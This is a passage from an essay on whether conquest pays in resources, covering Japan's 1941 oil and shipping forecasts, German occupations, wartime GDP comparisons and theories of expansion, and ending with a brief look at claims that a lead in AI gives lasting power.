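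Japanese negotiators went to Batavia, the capital of the Dutch East Indies, in September 1940 and asked for more than 3 million tonnes of oil a year, several times what Japan had been buying. The Dutch authorities increased their sales but, with British support, refused the full amount. The talks broke down on 18 June 1941. Two weeks later Japan's leaders decided to occupy southern Indochina. According to *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, a postwar account of Japanese planning, they wanted to strengthen Japan's position in the region and use military pressure to make the Dutch sell more oil.

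The United States froze Japanese assets on 25 July, and Britain and the Netherlands soon did the same. On 1 August the United States also stopped oil exports to Japan by requiring licences that officials did not grant. In 1940, according to Okazaki and Okubo, the United States had supplied 76.7 per cent of Japan's petroleum imports and the Dutch East Indies 14.6 per cent. In trying to get more oil from the Dutch East Indies, Japan had lost the suppliers of more than nine tenths of its imports.

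The Japanese government and high command had good reason to expect the embargo, although the postwar account describes it as a complete surprise to them. The Americans had been tightening restrictions on trade with Japan since 1940, and Roosevelt announced on 24 July, before the troops moved in, that he would stop oil shipments unless Japan left Indochina. Japan was poorly prepared for the consequences. As late as March 1941, its naval staff had made only a very rough study of a total war against the United States and Britain.

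### The planners' arithmetic

On 6 September 1941, Japan's leaders agreed in the emperor's presence to decide on war if diplomacy offered no prospect of success by early October, according to the University of Virginia Law Library's *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941 (Tentative Translation)*. In a speech published as *Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference*, Suzuki Teiichi, who ran the Planning Board, said Japan had spent 660 million yen on critical materials since late 1940. It had also tried to trade with Germany and the Soviet Union, but Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in June had ended those efforts. Suzuki expected liquid fuel to run out by June or July 1942, however strictly the government rationed civilians.

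He thought Japan could capture the key points in the south in three or four months, begin receiving petroleum, bauxite, nickel, rubber and tin after about six months, and make full use of them after two years. In the meantime, he expected industrial production to fall by about half, mainly because the armed forces would need so many ships. Some goods, including high-octane petrol, would remain scarce even after a successful conquest.

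Okazaki and Okubo report a longer estimate, that stocks would run out within two years. The two estimates may be based on different stocks or rates of use. The Planning Board's figures for the next imperial conference, on 5 November, are closer to the two-year estimate. Nobutaka Ike translated the records of that conference in *Japan's Decision for War* (1967).

| Oil (million kilolitres) | First year of war | Second year | Third year |
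|---|---|---|---|
| Stock at the start | 8.40 | 4.05 | 1.65 |
| Expected from the Indies | 0.30 | 2.00 | 4.50 |
| Domestic and synthetic oil | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Expected use | 5.20 | 5.00 | 4.75 |
| Stock at the end | 4.05 | 1.65 | 2.20 |

The planners expected Japan to use about 430,000 kilolitres a month in the first year. At that rate, the stock would have lasted about 22 months without oil from the Indies. With it, Japan could fight for at least three years, but with little to spare. The planners wanted to keep 1.5 million kilolitres in reserve at all times, and at the end of the second year they would have only 150,000 more than that, enough for 11 days.

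The oil forecast depended on a shipping forecast. In late October the military told a conference of government and military leaders that it expected to lose 800,000 to 1 million gross tons of merchant ships a year (a gross ton measures a ship's volume). Okazaki and Okubo take this figure from the army's record of the discussions. *Conclusions Reached After Study*, a postwar reconstruction of the same meetings, reports finding no information about the estimate, so little is known about how the military arrived at it.

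The planners hoped to build about 600,000 tons of ships a year and to keep 3 million tons for civilian use, enough to import the raw materials industry needed. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *The War Against Japanese Transportation 1941-1945* (1947), based on records and interviews collected after the surrender, puts Japan's merchant fleet at the start of the war at about 6 million tons. The army and navy had taken nearly 4.1 million of this, leaving only 1.9 million for civilian use.

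### Nagano's case for an early war

At the September conference, Admiral Nagano Osami, chief of the naval general staff, made the military case for a quick decision. In *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference*, he argued that Japan was using up its oil and other stocks every day while the United States was rapidly strengthening its forces, and that by the second half of 1942 Japan would find it difficult to oppose them. If war was unavoidable, he argued, it was better to start it soon.

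Van Evera calls this kind of reasoning a window, and it was much like Hitler's in August 1939. Japan's window was closing because its own strength was falling in absolute terms while its enemy's grew. In October, officials found further evidence of this. American, British and Dutch air strength in the region had risen by more than 10 per cent in two months, and the armies in the Philippines and Malaya were growing by about 4,000 men a month. According to the diplomatic part of the study, there were advantages in waiting until March 1942, when Britain and the Soviet Union might be weaker. According to the military part, waiting that long would make an attack impossible, and the officials settled on early December at the latest.

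Nagano was much less confident about how the war would end. He expected the Americans to fight a long war even if Japan won a great naval battle, and he admitted that Japan had no means of conquering the United States or breaking its will to fight. A long war was "what we least desire", he said, because Japan had so few resources at home. He proposed to seize the southern resources at the start and build a position the Americans could not break. After that, the outcome would depend on Japan's total strength and on events in the rest of the world.

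When Japanese leaders spoke of events elsewhere, they largely meant German victories. In October 1941 they expected Germany to take the Caucasus oilfields soon, and then the Near East and Suez. The Soviet army began its counter-offensive outside Moscow on 5 December, two days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

### What the oilfields produced and what reached Japan

The first part of the plan succeeded. Allied engineers damaged many wells and refineries before they left, but they did less harm than the Soviet workers at Maikop. Japan had also sent many of its own oil workers with the invasion forces. Japanese engineers repaired some refineries and built others, and the prime minister, Tojo Hideki, announced that they had solved the country's oil problem, according to Financial History (2020).

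The table converts the November forecast into barrels and compares it with the results, which come from the Strategic Bombing Survey's oil and shipping statistics, including those in its separate study *Oil in Japan's War* (1946).

| Year | Crude produced in the southern fields (million barrels) | Oil Japan expected from them (million barrels) | Oil that reached Japan (million barrels) | Tankers built (thousand gross tons) | Tankers sunk (thousand gross tons) |
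|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 25.9 | 2 | 10.5 | 20 | 10 |
| 1943 | 49.6 | 13 | 14.5 | 255 | 169 |
| 1944 | 36.9 | 28 | 5.0 | 624 | 755 |

Japan received about five times as much oil as its planners had forecast for 1942, and slightly more than they had forecast for 1943. In 1944 it received less than a fifth of the forecast. *January-May 1945, Cutting the Empire in Two* gives the figures as 4,975,000 barrels received against 28,500,000 forecast. The fields still produced more crude in 1944 than in 1942, but the share that reached Japan had fallen from about 40 per cent to 13 per cent.

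Some of the remaining oil was still useful because ships and aircraft stationed in the south burned it. In 1944 much of the fleet moved to anchorages near Singapore and Borneo to be close to its fuel. That kept the ships fueled but took them far from the factories and shipyards in Japan that provided their ammunition, aircraft and repairs.

Conquest also brought Japan less oil than trade had. Japan received about 30 million barrels from the south in three years of war. In 1940 alone, according to the survey, it had imported about 37 million, most of them from the United States.

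### The sea route

The oil had to travel about 5,000 kilometres by sea from Sumatra to Japan. Just before the war, a naval officer, Oi Atsushi, failed to persuade his colleagues that obtaining oil in the Indies and transporting it home were completely different problems, and that transport was the harder one. The navy had planned for decades to win a single great fleet battle and gave little thought to escorting merchant ships. During the First World War it had set up a department to study the European fighting, including Britain's defence against submarines, but it made little use of the findings.

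Van Evera regards this as one of the basic contradictions in Japanese thinking. The First World War had persuaded Japanese officers that they needed an empire, but it had also shown that a stronger navy could cut off an overseas one. Germany was connected to its European conquests by rail, whereas Japan's new supplies had to come by sea, which exposed them to the same risk of being cut off that had made Japan want them.

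The US Navy had also prepared for a battle between fleets, but after Pearl Harbor it ordered unrestricted submarine and air attacks on Japanese shipping, partly because it had lost so many of its large warships. American submarines achieved little at first, and their torpedoes often ran at the wrong depth or failed to explode. Once the navy had corrected these faults in 1943, it began sending submarines out in groups, and that autumn it directed more of them at the oil routes. Financial History reports that Japanese tankers were still carrying about 1.75 million barrels a month from the south in August 1943.

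The military had forecast shipping losses of 200,000 to 250,000 gross tons a quarter. Cargo ship losses alone reached 300,000 to 400,000 tons a quarter in the second half of 1942 and more than 600,000 in the third quarter of 1943. Tanker losses stayed between 20,000 and 70,000 tons a quarter during 1943, then passed 200,000 in the first quarter of 1944. From September 1943 to the end of 1944, submarines sank 3 million tons of merchant ships, or about 2.25 million tons a year, more than double the highest forecast for losses from all causes.

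In November 1943 the navy set up a headquarters for escorting merchant ships. Nagano said at its opening that this might be like calling the doctor after the patient was critically ill. There were too few escorts, and many were small and lacked good equipment for finding submarines. Convoys also reduced how much the remaining ships could carry, because vessels had to wait for one another, take longer routes and travel at the speed of the slowest.

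Japan wasted shipping in other ways too. The army, the navy and the civilian authorities ran separate fleets throughout the war, and they largely failed to load military ships with raw materials for the journey home. As a result, empty ships passed each other while factories waited for ore. Japan could have corrected this without more ships or a stronger navy, so American submarines caused only part of the shortage.

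The sea route closed in stages. In the last three months of 1944, during the fighting for the Philippines, Japan lost more than 1.3 million tons of shipping, over a third of what it had left. American aircraft carriers entered the South China Sea in January 1945 and sank another tenth. When Japan stopped sending convoys to Singapore in March, it still controlled the oilfields but could no longer ship their oil home.

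Japan's experience in the Indies shows a weakness in the U − E test. The oilfields themselves were highly cumulative, because they produced a great deal and took few troops to hold. The main expense was shipping the oil thousands of kilometres, which took tankers, escorts and the steel to replace them. Counting shipping as a cost of extraction would have made the oil look much less valuable in 1941, though still worth having as long as most of the tankers got through.

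### How Japan adapted

Okazaki and Okubo emphasise that Japan kept fighting for more than three and a half years despite these losses. In May 1942 the government put the navy in charge of merchant shipbuilding. Each private shipyard concentrated on one or two standard designs. These ships used less steel and were quicker to build, but they sailed more slowly and wore out sooner. Workers assembled them from prefabricated blocks and welded the parts electrically, and the navy planned the timetable for every vessel.

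Output of new cargo ships rose from about 60,000 gross tons a quarter in 1942 to between 200,000 and 300,000 in 1944, and tanker output rose even faster. Shipyards also converted many cargo ships into tankers. Okazaki and Okubo calculate that if construction and conversion had stayed at their 1942 average, Japan's shipping would have collapsed much earlier. Their calculation probably overstates the difference a little, since a smaller fleet would have offered American submarines fewer targets.

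Every new ship used materials and workers that Japan needed elsewhere. Private yards had built many of Japan's warships, but merchant ships took up a growing share of their work. By sinking tankers and freighters, American submarines therefore also reduced the number of new warships Japan could build.

Pig iron, domestic scrap and Chinese ore made up for the lost American scrap and kept steel production fairly high until 1944. Japan's real imports fell by 55 per cent between 1940 and 1944, while its total output fell by less than 1 per cent. The output figure makes the economy look healthier than it was, because arms production took a much larger share of output in 1944 and left people with less to eat and to buy. Japan also needed its output to grow, because its main enemy's output was growing rapidly.

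Oil had fewer substitutes than steel. Penn State's *The Prize, Chapter 18 Overview*, a summary of Yergin's history, describes how Japan made industrial oil from soybeans, peanuts, coconuts and castor beans, and fuel alcohol from potatoes, sugar and rice. Some of these were food crops, and Japan was already short of food. Synthetic fuel production reached about 1 million barrels in 1943, or 8 per cent of the target. By 1944 civilian petrol use had fallen to 4 per cent of its 1940 level, so further rationing could save almost nothing.

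The Strategic Bombing Survey found that Japan's imports of 16 bulk goods, including coal, iron ore, bauxite and rice, fell from 20 million tonnes in 1941 to 10 million in 1944 and 2.7 million in the first half of 1945. In its plan for April to June 1945, the government put food ahead of materials for weapons because it feared unrest. American bombers had begun dropping mines in Japanese waters in late March, and the mines sank or disabled more than 670,000 tons of shipping. By the surrender, the steel ships still usable around Japan, Korea and the nearby coasts amounted to 12 per cent of the fleet Japan had when the war began.

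### The choice between war and withdrawal from China

The best argument that Japan chose war rationally starts from August 1941, when its leaders could accept American terms, wait or fight. Waiting was the worst choice, because in a year or two the navy would run out of fuel and Japan would have to accept whatever terms it was offered. Fighting at once gave it some chance of holding a self-sufficient empire, especially if Germany won in Europe. The American strategist Jeffrey Record, quoted in Citizendium's *Japanese decision for war in 1941*, concludes that Japanese pride and the threat of economic destruction by the United States dictated the decision.

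Japan's forecasts partly support this argument. The planners did not assume that the Indies would solve everything, and their estimates for the first two years were, if anything, too low. But they still forecast that the oil would barely last, and Nagano could not say how Japan would make the United States stop fighting. The case for war therefore rested mainly on the belief that accepting American terms would be intolerable.

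The central American demand was that Japan withdraw from China and Indochina, and Roosevelt would not resume oil sales unless it did. But Japan's minimum terms of 6 September required the United States and Britain not to obstruct its efforts to settle the war in China. Time magazine reported that the Japanese cabinet was willing to leave Southeast Asia and Siberia alone in return for oil and recognition of its conquests in China.

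Some Japanese ministers considered giving way. On 12 October the prime minister, Konoe Fumimaro, met four of his ministers. Minutes held by JACAR, an online archive of Japanese government records, show that the foreign minister, Toyoda Teijiro, said there was still room for an agreement. Konoe and Toyoda raised the possibility of withdrawing troops from China, and Tojo, then army minister, strongly opposed it. Two days later he argued in cabinet that withdrawal would throw away the gains of the war and endanger Manchukuo and even Korea. Konoe resigned that week, and Tojo succeeded him.

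Withdrawing from China would still have left Japan dependent on American oil, which the United States could have cut off again in a later dispute. The army might also have rebelled, as some of its officers had in 1936. But the war in China had been draining Japan's resources for four years without bringing it any significant amount of oil. Ending it would have freed men, ships and steel, and removed the Americans' main reason for the embargo. Van Evera points out that Japan's economy had grown very quickly between 1871 and 1929 without needing an empire. War with the United States was rational only for a government that had already decided to stay in China under almost any circumstances.

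The United States also had other choices. Van Evera asks why it made withdrawal from China a condition of peace only in July 1941, after Japan had been fighting there for four years. He suggests that Americans exaggerated the value of the Chinese market and Japan's loyalty to Germany. In November Japan offered to leave southern Indochina if the United States would supply oil and stop obstructing a settlement in China. An agreement limited to oil and Indochina might have postponed the war, but it would also have let Japan keep fighting the Chinese with American fuel.

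Japan could also have attacked the Dutch and British colonies and left the American-held Philippines alone. Officials considered this in October and rejected it because they were certain that the United States would enter the war, and did not want American bases beside their route south. Those bases could indeed threaten the tankers, but it was less clear that the United States would go to war over Dutch oilfields. By attacking Pearl Harbor and the Philippines, Japan made American entry certain and brought in the navy best able to stop the oil from reaching Japan.

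## What the six cases show together, and the dispute over motive

German and Japanese planners wanted raw materials and farmland above all, but conquest yielded most where there were factories. The table compares the six cases. A low transfer discount means the conqueror got nearly as much from a resource as its owner had. Only occupied Western Europe has figures good enough for a numerical estimate, so the other grades are judgements.

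| Prize | Expected gain | Net yield | Transfer discount | Alternative supply | Rivals' reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel, rubber and ore from within Germany | Self-sufficiency wherever feasible in four years | Higher output at high cost, with fuel still short | None, since Germany already owned them | Imports, if Germany had rearmed more slowly | Little |
| Austria and the Czech lands, with Romanian oil by treaty | Food for 5 to 6 million people and recruits for 12 divisions | Gold, currency, tanks and arms factories, but not the food | Low | Trade, limited by lack of currency | Guarantees to Poland and Romania, faster rearmament |
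| Occupied Western Europe | The defeat of France more than its output | About a third of prewar output a year | Middling (two fifths to a half) | Trade with neutral neighbours | Britain fought on and blockaded the region |
| Soviet grain and oil | Food for the whole army, and the Caucasus oilfields | Grain eaten mostly in the east, some manganese, almost no oil | High | Growing Soviet deliveries, which the invasion ended | Soviet mobilization, with British and American aid |
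| Manchuria and China | Heavy industry ready for war by 1941 | Coal and iron, but Japan sent more than it received | Middling in Manchuria, high in China | Purchases, mainly from the United States | Soviet build-up, aid to China, American embargoes |
| Southeast Asian oil | Enough oil to fight for three years | Above forecast in 1942–43, under a fifth of it in 1944 | Low at the wells, high once the sea route failed | American oil, if Japan left China | War with the United States |

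Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, notes that France supplied Germany with as much food as all the occupied Soviet territory, and more industrial materials. He finds this ironic because Germany had meant to become self-sufficient by occupying the east, and occupied France only because of how the war developed.

Part of the reason is that the economies of poor farming countries tend to collapse when they are attacked. As industry turns to weapons, it makes fewer goods that peasants want to buy, so peasants keep their food and the towns run short of it. Poor countries also have fewer officials, railways and markets through which a government or an occupier could collect the food.

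The belief that conquest reinforces itself combines three claims that can be true or false separately: that states with large resource bases win long wars, that conquest can transfer a resource base from one state to another, and that the gain from conquest will outweigh the hostility it causes.

### Do large resource bases win long wars?

Harrison estimated the gross domestic product (GDP) of the great powers on each side, in constant prices. He counts the United States and the Soviet Union as Allies from 1938, although neither was fighting the Axis until 1941. He counts France on the German side after its defeat in 1940. The figures below correct a spreadsheet error in the printed book's figures for Soviet output, which Harrison explains in *Economics of WW2*.

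| Year | Allied GDP divided by Axis GDP | Soviet GDP divided by German GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 1939 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 1940 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 1941 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 1942 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 1943 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 1944 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| 1945 | 5.0 | 1.1 |

The wartime Allies always had at least twice the economic output of the Axis. Between 1942 and 1944 they used it to build about two and a half times as many combat aircraft as the Axis and five times as many tanks. Harrison argues that surprise, speed and skill let Germany and Japan defeat richer opponents until about the end of 1941, and that economic strength decided the war after that. German and Japanese planners were therefore right that a long war favours the side with more resources, which was a good reason for them not to start one.

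The war between Germany and the Soviet Union fits this claim less well. The Soviet economy was smaller than Germany's from 1941 to 1944, but the Red Army still did most of the fighting against Germany. The Soviet government partly made up for the gap by moving 44 per cent of national output from civilian to military use in two years. It also had American and British aid, and Germany had to keep some of its forces in the west. A country with a smaller economy can win if it mobilizes a larger share of its output and has rich allies.

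Britain is a different kind of exception. It depended heavily on imported food and fuel, the weakness that German and Japanese planners feared most, but it mobilized without any major breakdown in supply. Harrison points out that Britain found it easier to bring in supplies from all over the world than the Axis did to exploit the poor regions it had conquered. A country in a long war needs access to resources, and it can have that without conquering its suppliers. But Britain's access depended on its navy and allies, and Germany and Japan could not expect to command the oceans.

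### How much did conquest transfer?

Measured by 1938 output, expansion roughly doubled the Axis economy. In 1938 Germany, Italy, Japan and their colonies had a combined GDP of about 750 billion dollars in 1990 prices. By 1942 the three powers had conquered, or gained as allies, countries whose 1938 GDP was another 800 billion. If every territory had still produced as much as in 1938, Allied GDP would have been only 1.3 times that of the Axis, or 1.1 times without China.

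Harrison suggests that this is roughly how Axis planners saw the future. They expected to take over rich territories intact and did not expect their enemies to mobilize very vigorously. In practice, incomes fell wherever the Axis conquered, and extracting anything became harder.

If the Axis had lost only half the value of its new territories, about the discount in Western Europe, the 800 billion would have been worth roughly 400 billion. The true figure must be lower, because the occupied parts of the Soviet Union and China yielded much less than France did. Meanwhile, on Harrison's figures, American GDP grew by 556 billion dollars, from 943 billion in 1940 to 1,499 billion in 1944. The growth of one enemy's economy was therefore probably worth more than all the Axis conquests together. Broadberry and Harrison put American growth even higher, at 72 per cent between 1940 and 1945.

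### Did the gain exceed the hostility?

The answer depends on the date. Harrison's ratios include countries that had not yet entered the war, so they hide how well Germany was doing before June 1941. The same GDP figures can be used to compare only the countries that were fighting each other in Europe:

- In 1939 Britain and France together had about 1.2 times the output of Germany and Austria.
- In early 1941 Britain had about half the output of Germany, Austria, Italy and occupied France.
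- In 1942 the Allies, now including the United States and the Soviet Union, had about twice the output of the whole Axis, including Japan.

The figure for early 1941 hardly changes if Canada, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa are added to Britain's side and six smaller occupied countries to Germany's. A German planner that spring could reasonably have concluded that conquest had left Germany better off.

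Germany then attacked the Soviet Union, and in December it declared war on the United States. Germany chose both wars, so it would be misleading to call this balancing. But it attacked the Soviet Union partly to get grain and oil that its earlier conquests had not supplied. A state that expects each conquest to make the next one easier will keep choosing new opponents, and Germany eventually chose two it could not defeat.

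The reaction to Germany's conquests also affected Japan. According to Van Evera, the United States began its naval expansion in earnest only after the fall of France in 1940. Japan had started building earlier, so for a short time it had the stronger navy in the Pacific, and its leaders knew that new American ships would end this advantage between 1942 and 1944. Germany's victory in France opened the way to Southeast Asia for Japan and, by prompting the American buildup, gave Japan a reason to attack before the new ships were ready. Japan's attack then brought the United States into the war.

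### Van Evera's verdict

Van Evera judges that industrial regions were highly cumulative in the mid-twentieth century, because Germany gained so much from its empire. But he also judges that states have overstated cumulativity "more often than not".

The Czech lands and Western Europe support the first part, but the Donets basin and Manchuria qualify it. The Donets basin was also an industrial region, yet Germany had to bring coal to it. Manchuria had some industry when Japan seized it, but Japan still put in more than it took out. Industrial regions were cumulative when the conqueror took them quickly and undamaged, and when the people who ran them kept working. Germany could not count on either in a country that was prepared to retreat and destroy what it left behind.

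There is also good evidence for the second part. German planners expected far too much from Soviet oil, and Japanese planners expected far too much from Manchurian fuel and steel. But both countries also underestimated or overlooked some gains. Japan got more oil from Southeast Asia in 1942 than it had forecast, and when Hitler argued for conquest in 1937, he didn't mention the gold and arms factories that turned out to be Germany's best gains. Leaders misjudged both which resources would be useful and how useful they would be.

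Six overlapping cases from two countries cannot show what states do "more often than not". Van Evera's evidence for that claim comes largely from the Cold War, when Americans exaggerated the value of poor countries' raw materials. President Eisenhower, for example, said Indochina's tin and tungsten made it a crucial prize.

The American diplomat George Kennan, whom Van Evera cites, thought that only five regions could produce modern military power in quantity: the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union, Japan, and the Rhine valley with the industrial areas around it. If Kennan was right, Germany and Japan each began the 1930s with one of the most valuable resources in the world. They put it at risk to get ore, oil and farmland, which were worth less and harder to exploit.

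### Growth without empires

Germany and Japan lost all their conquests in 1945, yet West Germany and Japan then grew rich. By the late 1980s, according to Harrison, their GDP per head was 70 to 80 per cent of the American level. This seems to show that they had never needed empires.

Some of their growth would have happened anyway. Both countries had fallen far behind the United States by 1950, and countries that are behind can grow quickly by rebuilding and by copying better methods. But this does not explain why the Soviet Union, which was also poor and badly damaged, failed to catch up even after gaining an empire in Eastern Europe. Central planning probably held it back more than the empire did, so the comparison shows only that an empire was not enough for it to catch up.

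A more serious objection is that the two countries prospered under American protection. American troops defended them, the American navy kept the sea routes open, and new institutions made it harder to shut them out of foreign markets. Nobody could have promised a German or Japanese government any of this in 1936, when tariffs were high and credit was scarce.

The objection is partly right, because it explains why trade looked riskier in the 1930s than it does in hindsight. But the United States gave this protection to governments that had given up expansion, and in the 1930s Germany and Japan caused much of the world's insecurity themselves. Even then, they could have bought most of what they needed if they had spent less on arms.

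West Germany and Japan became rich through trade after the war, which shows that a crowded industrial country with few raw materials can do so, contrary to what Hitler claimed. Their success does not settle the other argument for empire, that such a country could not survive a long blockade, because neither ever faced one. They came closest in 1973, when Arab oil producers cut their exports. Both countries paid more for oil and learned to use less of it, but the producers were not at war with them and no navy was stopping their tankers.

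### Ideology and domestic politics

None of this shows that leaders pursued expansion because they believed captured resources would help them conquer more. They might have wanted conquest for other reasons and used the fear of blockade to justify it.

Racial ideology is the most obvious alternative explanation in Germany's case. Long before he took power, Hitler had said that he wanted to destroy the Soviet Union and the Jews of Europe and to settle Germans in the east. Ideology explains some decisions that economic calculation cannot, such as the murder of Jews whose labour Germany needed. It also explains why Hitler gave up Germany's businesslike relations with the Soviet Union in 1933, for no obvious practical benefit.

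Van Evera tested this explanation against his own theory of windows, or temporary military advantages. If ideology had determined Hitler's strategy, he argues, Germany should have fought the Soviet Union and stayed on good terms with Britain. Instead Hitler made a pact with Stalin and fought France and Britain first. Van Evera thinks windows explain this order better. In November 1939 Hitler told his commanders that the balance of forces could never be more favourable. He also wanted to protect the Ruhr, whose output he had called essential to the war, from attack through the Low Countries.

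Van Evera's test is better evidence about the order of Hitler's wars than about their purpose. Hitler had written in the 1920s that defeating France would be worthwhile only if it allowed Germany to expand elsewhere, so a war in the west could still serve an ideological aim in the east. He probably chose his main target and victims for ideological reasons, while military opportunity affected the timing. Fear of blockade gave him another reason to want land in the east.

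The political scientist Jack Snyder looks for the cause in domestic politics. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), he argues that governments expand too far when a few groups, such as an army, a navy and heavy industry, have to share power. Each group wants a programme of expansion that benefits itself and that everyone else helps to pay for. The groups settle their differences by supporting one another's programmes, so the country takes on more enemies than any of them wanted. To win public support, the groups spread myths about security, including the idea that each conquest makes the next easier. On this account, that belief is mostly a product of the drive to expand.

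Japan provides the best evidence for Snyder's argument. In August 1936 the government adopted a policy that endorsed both the army's plans on the mainland and the navy's advance to the south. In July 1941 it again decided to move south while preparing for a possible war against the Soviet Union. A government choosing the easiest way to get oil would have had little reason to do both.

But some Japanese officers clearly believed what they said about resources. Ishiwara opposed the war in China because it would ruin his industrial plan, and he lost his position as a result. Snyder's theory also fits Nazi Germany poorly, since Hitler did not need to bargain with rival groups once he was in power. Snyder may be right that Hitler's ideas came partly from the propaganda of earlier German elites, but by the 1930s Hitler believed those ideas himself.

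### Three economic explanations

Other scholars think the economic fears were reasonable, or at least had a real basis. Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that trade keeps the peace only as long as governments expect it to continue. A country that depends on imports and expects to lose them may fight while it still can.

Copeland's theory fits Japan in 1941 very well. Van Evera reports that after the embargo, Tojo feared Japan would become "a third-class nation" within two or three years if it did nothing. The German attack on the Soviet Union is harder to explain this way, since Soviet deliveries were increasing when Germany invaded. Copeland could reply that Hitler expected Stalin to stop them later, but he would need evidence of this from before Hitler decided to attack, because an expectation inferred from the attack cannot also explain it.

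Bonfatti and O'Rourke's *Growth, Import Dependence and War* (2014) models mathematically how such fears arise. The model has two industrial countries, a leader and a follower that is catching up. Each needs one unit of raw material per unit of industrial capacity, and only the leader can blockade the other.

In an invented example, both countries have factories that can use 100 units of raw material, and the follower can mine 60 at home. A blockade would cut its output to 60 per cent of the leader's. Both countries then double their industry, but the follower's mines grow by only a fifth, to 72. The follower is now twice as rich in peacetime, but a blockade would cut its output to 36 per cent of the leader's. It may therefore prefer to fight early, even though its economy is growing. The leader could prevent the war by giving up its ability to blockade, but it may refuse if the follower is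 catching up so fast that it would soon become a threat.

This is useful because most theories of this kind predict that the leader will attack a rising rival, whereas in 1941 the rising rival, Japan, attacked the United States. Bonfatti and O'Rourke also apply the model to Hitler's war on the Soviet Union, although they do not claim it explains the whole Second World War. The model works less well for Germany because the country with the power to blockade it was Britain, which Hitler had hoped to keep out of the war. The model helps explain why he wanted resources he could reach by land, but not why he risked a blockade to get them.

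*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) starts from a different problem. A powerful state can use its control of markets and resources to take part of what a weaker state produces, and it cannot credibly promise not to. The weaker state then has less reason to invest. In the model, the weaker state expects to keep a share of its output that matches its chance of winning a war.

Suppose, for example, that investing *I* units produces 20√*I* units of goods. Each further unit invested then adds 10/√*I*. A country that keeps everything it makes will invest 100 units, because beyond that point each extra unit invested adds less than one unit of goods. It produces 200 and gains 100. A country that expects to keep a quarter of its output will stop at 6.25 units. It produces 50, and the total gain, which it has to share with the stronger state, is only 43.75. The two states together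 therefore lose 56.25 units of potential gain in every period of peace. If that loss is large enough compared with the losses from fighting, they cannot find a bargain that both prefer to war, even though the weaker one will probably lose.

Germany and Japan were weaker than the United States, but the gap had narrowed. Monteiro and Debs report that Japan's economy rose from 15 per cent of the size of the American one in 1929 to 23 per cent in 1940, and Germany's from 31 per cent in 1929 to 43 per cent in 1938. They argue that the United States restricted trade because it feared what the two countries would do with greater economic power.

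The same figures also count against the theory. Japan's economy grew relative to America's during a decade in which it bought most of its oil from the United States. The Depression had hit the American economy unusually hard, which exaggerates the change, but there is little sign that peace was limiting Japan's growth. The serious restrictions came after Japan had invaded China. For Germany, Monteiro and Debs mainly explain why Hitler declared war on the United States in December 1941, by which time he had already invaded most of his neighbours.

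### Belief or pretext?

Secret documents are better evidence of what leaders believed than public speeches. Hitler's secret memorandum of 1936 and Japan's secret oil forecasts of 1941 both treat the shortage of raw materials as a real danger. Germany also spent heavily on synthetic fuel and poor-quality ore, which it would hardly have done for propaganda. But this spending shows only that its leaders expected a blockade, which a government that wanted war for racial reasons would also have had to prepare for.

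A better test of motive is what leaders did when they could get resources without conquest. If they mainly feared running short, a secure supply should have made them less interested in conquest. Germany could have eased its shortages in 1936 by rearming more slowly, and Japan might have recovered its oil supply in 1941 by leaving China. Both governments refused. They may have doubted that the supplies would last, but they also had aims they would not give up in exchange for resources.

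How an occupier behaves when its aims conflict also helps show its motives. The wish for resources restrained Nazi ideology in the Czech lands, where Germany kept factory workers fed, but reinforced it in the Soviet Union, where Germany planned to starve the cities.

The Japanese records also show how little some leaders examined their belief in the value of conquest. At a conference in October 1941, the army's chief of staff, Sugiyama Gen, said they could not spend four or five days on further study. Van Evera finds no sign that leaders at these conferences ever seriously discussed whether Japan could win. This could mean that they held the belief so firmly that they saw no need to check it, or that they had already decided to fight.

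One episode came close to a direct test of Hitler's motive. In April 1939 Roosevelt asked him to promise not to attack some thirty countries, and offered talks on disarmament and trade in return. Monteiro and Debs argue that no American promise of fair trade could have been binding, so Hitler had reason to distrust the offer. But he ridiculed the message in the Reichstag instead of asking what guarantees he could get or demanding supplies in advance as a sign of good faith. A leader whose main concern was access to raw materials would probably have tried to find out what the Americans were willing to sell.

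## Claims that a lead in AI compounds into lasting power

The winner-take-all claim is that the first country or company to reach a certain level of AI will gain a permanent lead. If this is right, AI would be an extremely cumulative resource in Van Evera's terms, since whoever had it could use it to get more AI and much else. The level of AI meant is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, or superintelligence, which would far surpass people at nearly all of it.

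### Three versions of the claim

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the boldest version of this claim in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to work like billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had better sensors, guided weapons and early stealth aircraft. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

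Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could give as large an advantage, and that a few months might suffice if AI progress became fast enough. In those months, AI could go from about as capable as people to far more capable. The leader could then disable its rivals' forces, including their nuclear weapons, and robot factories would make its economy grow by tens of per cent a year. Lawfare points out that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund based on this thesis, which gave him a financial interest in persuading people of it.

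Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, relies more on diplomacy. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer countries that supported it a share of AI's other benefits. As more countries joined, the remaining rivals would find it better to accept the same bargain than to compete. Amodei hopes this would let democracies turn even a temporary lead into a durable one. He calls the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed, and says it would be very difficult to achieve.

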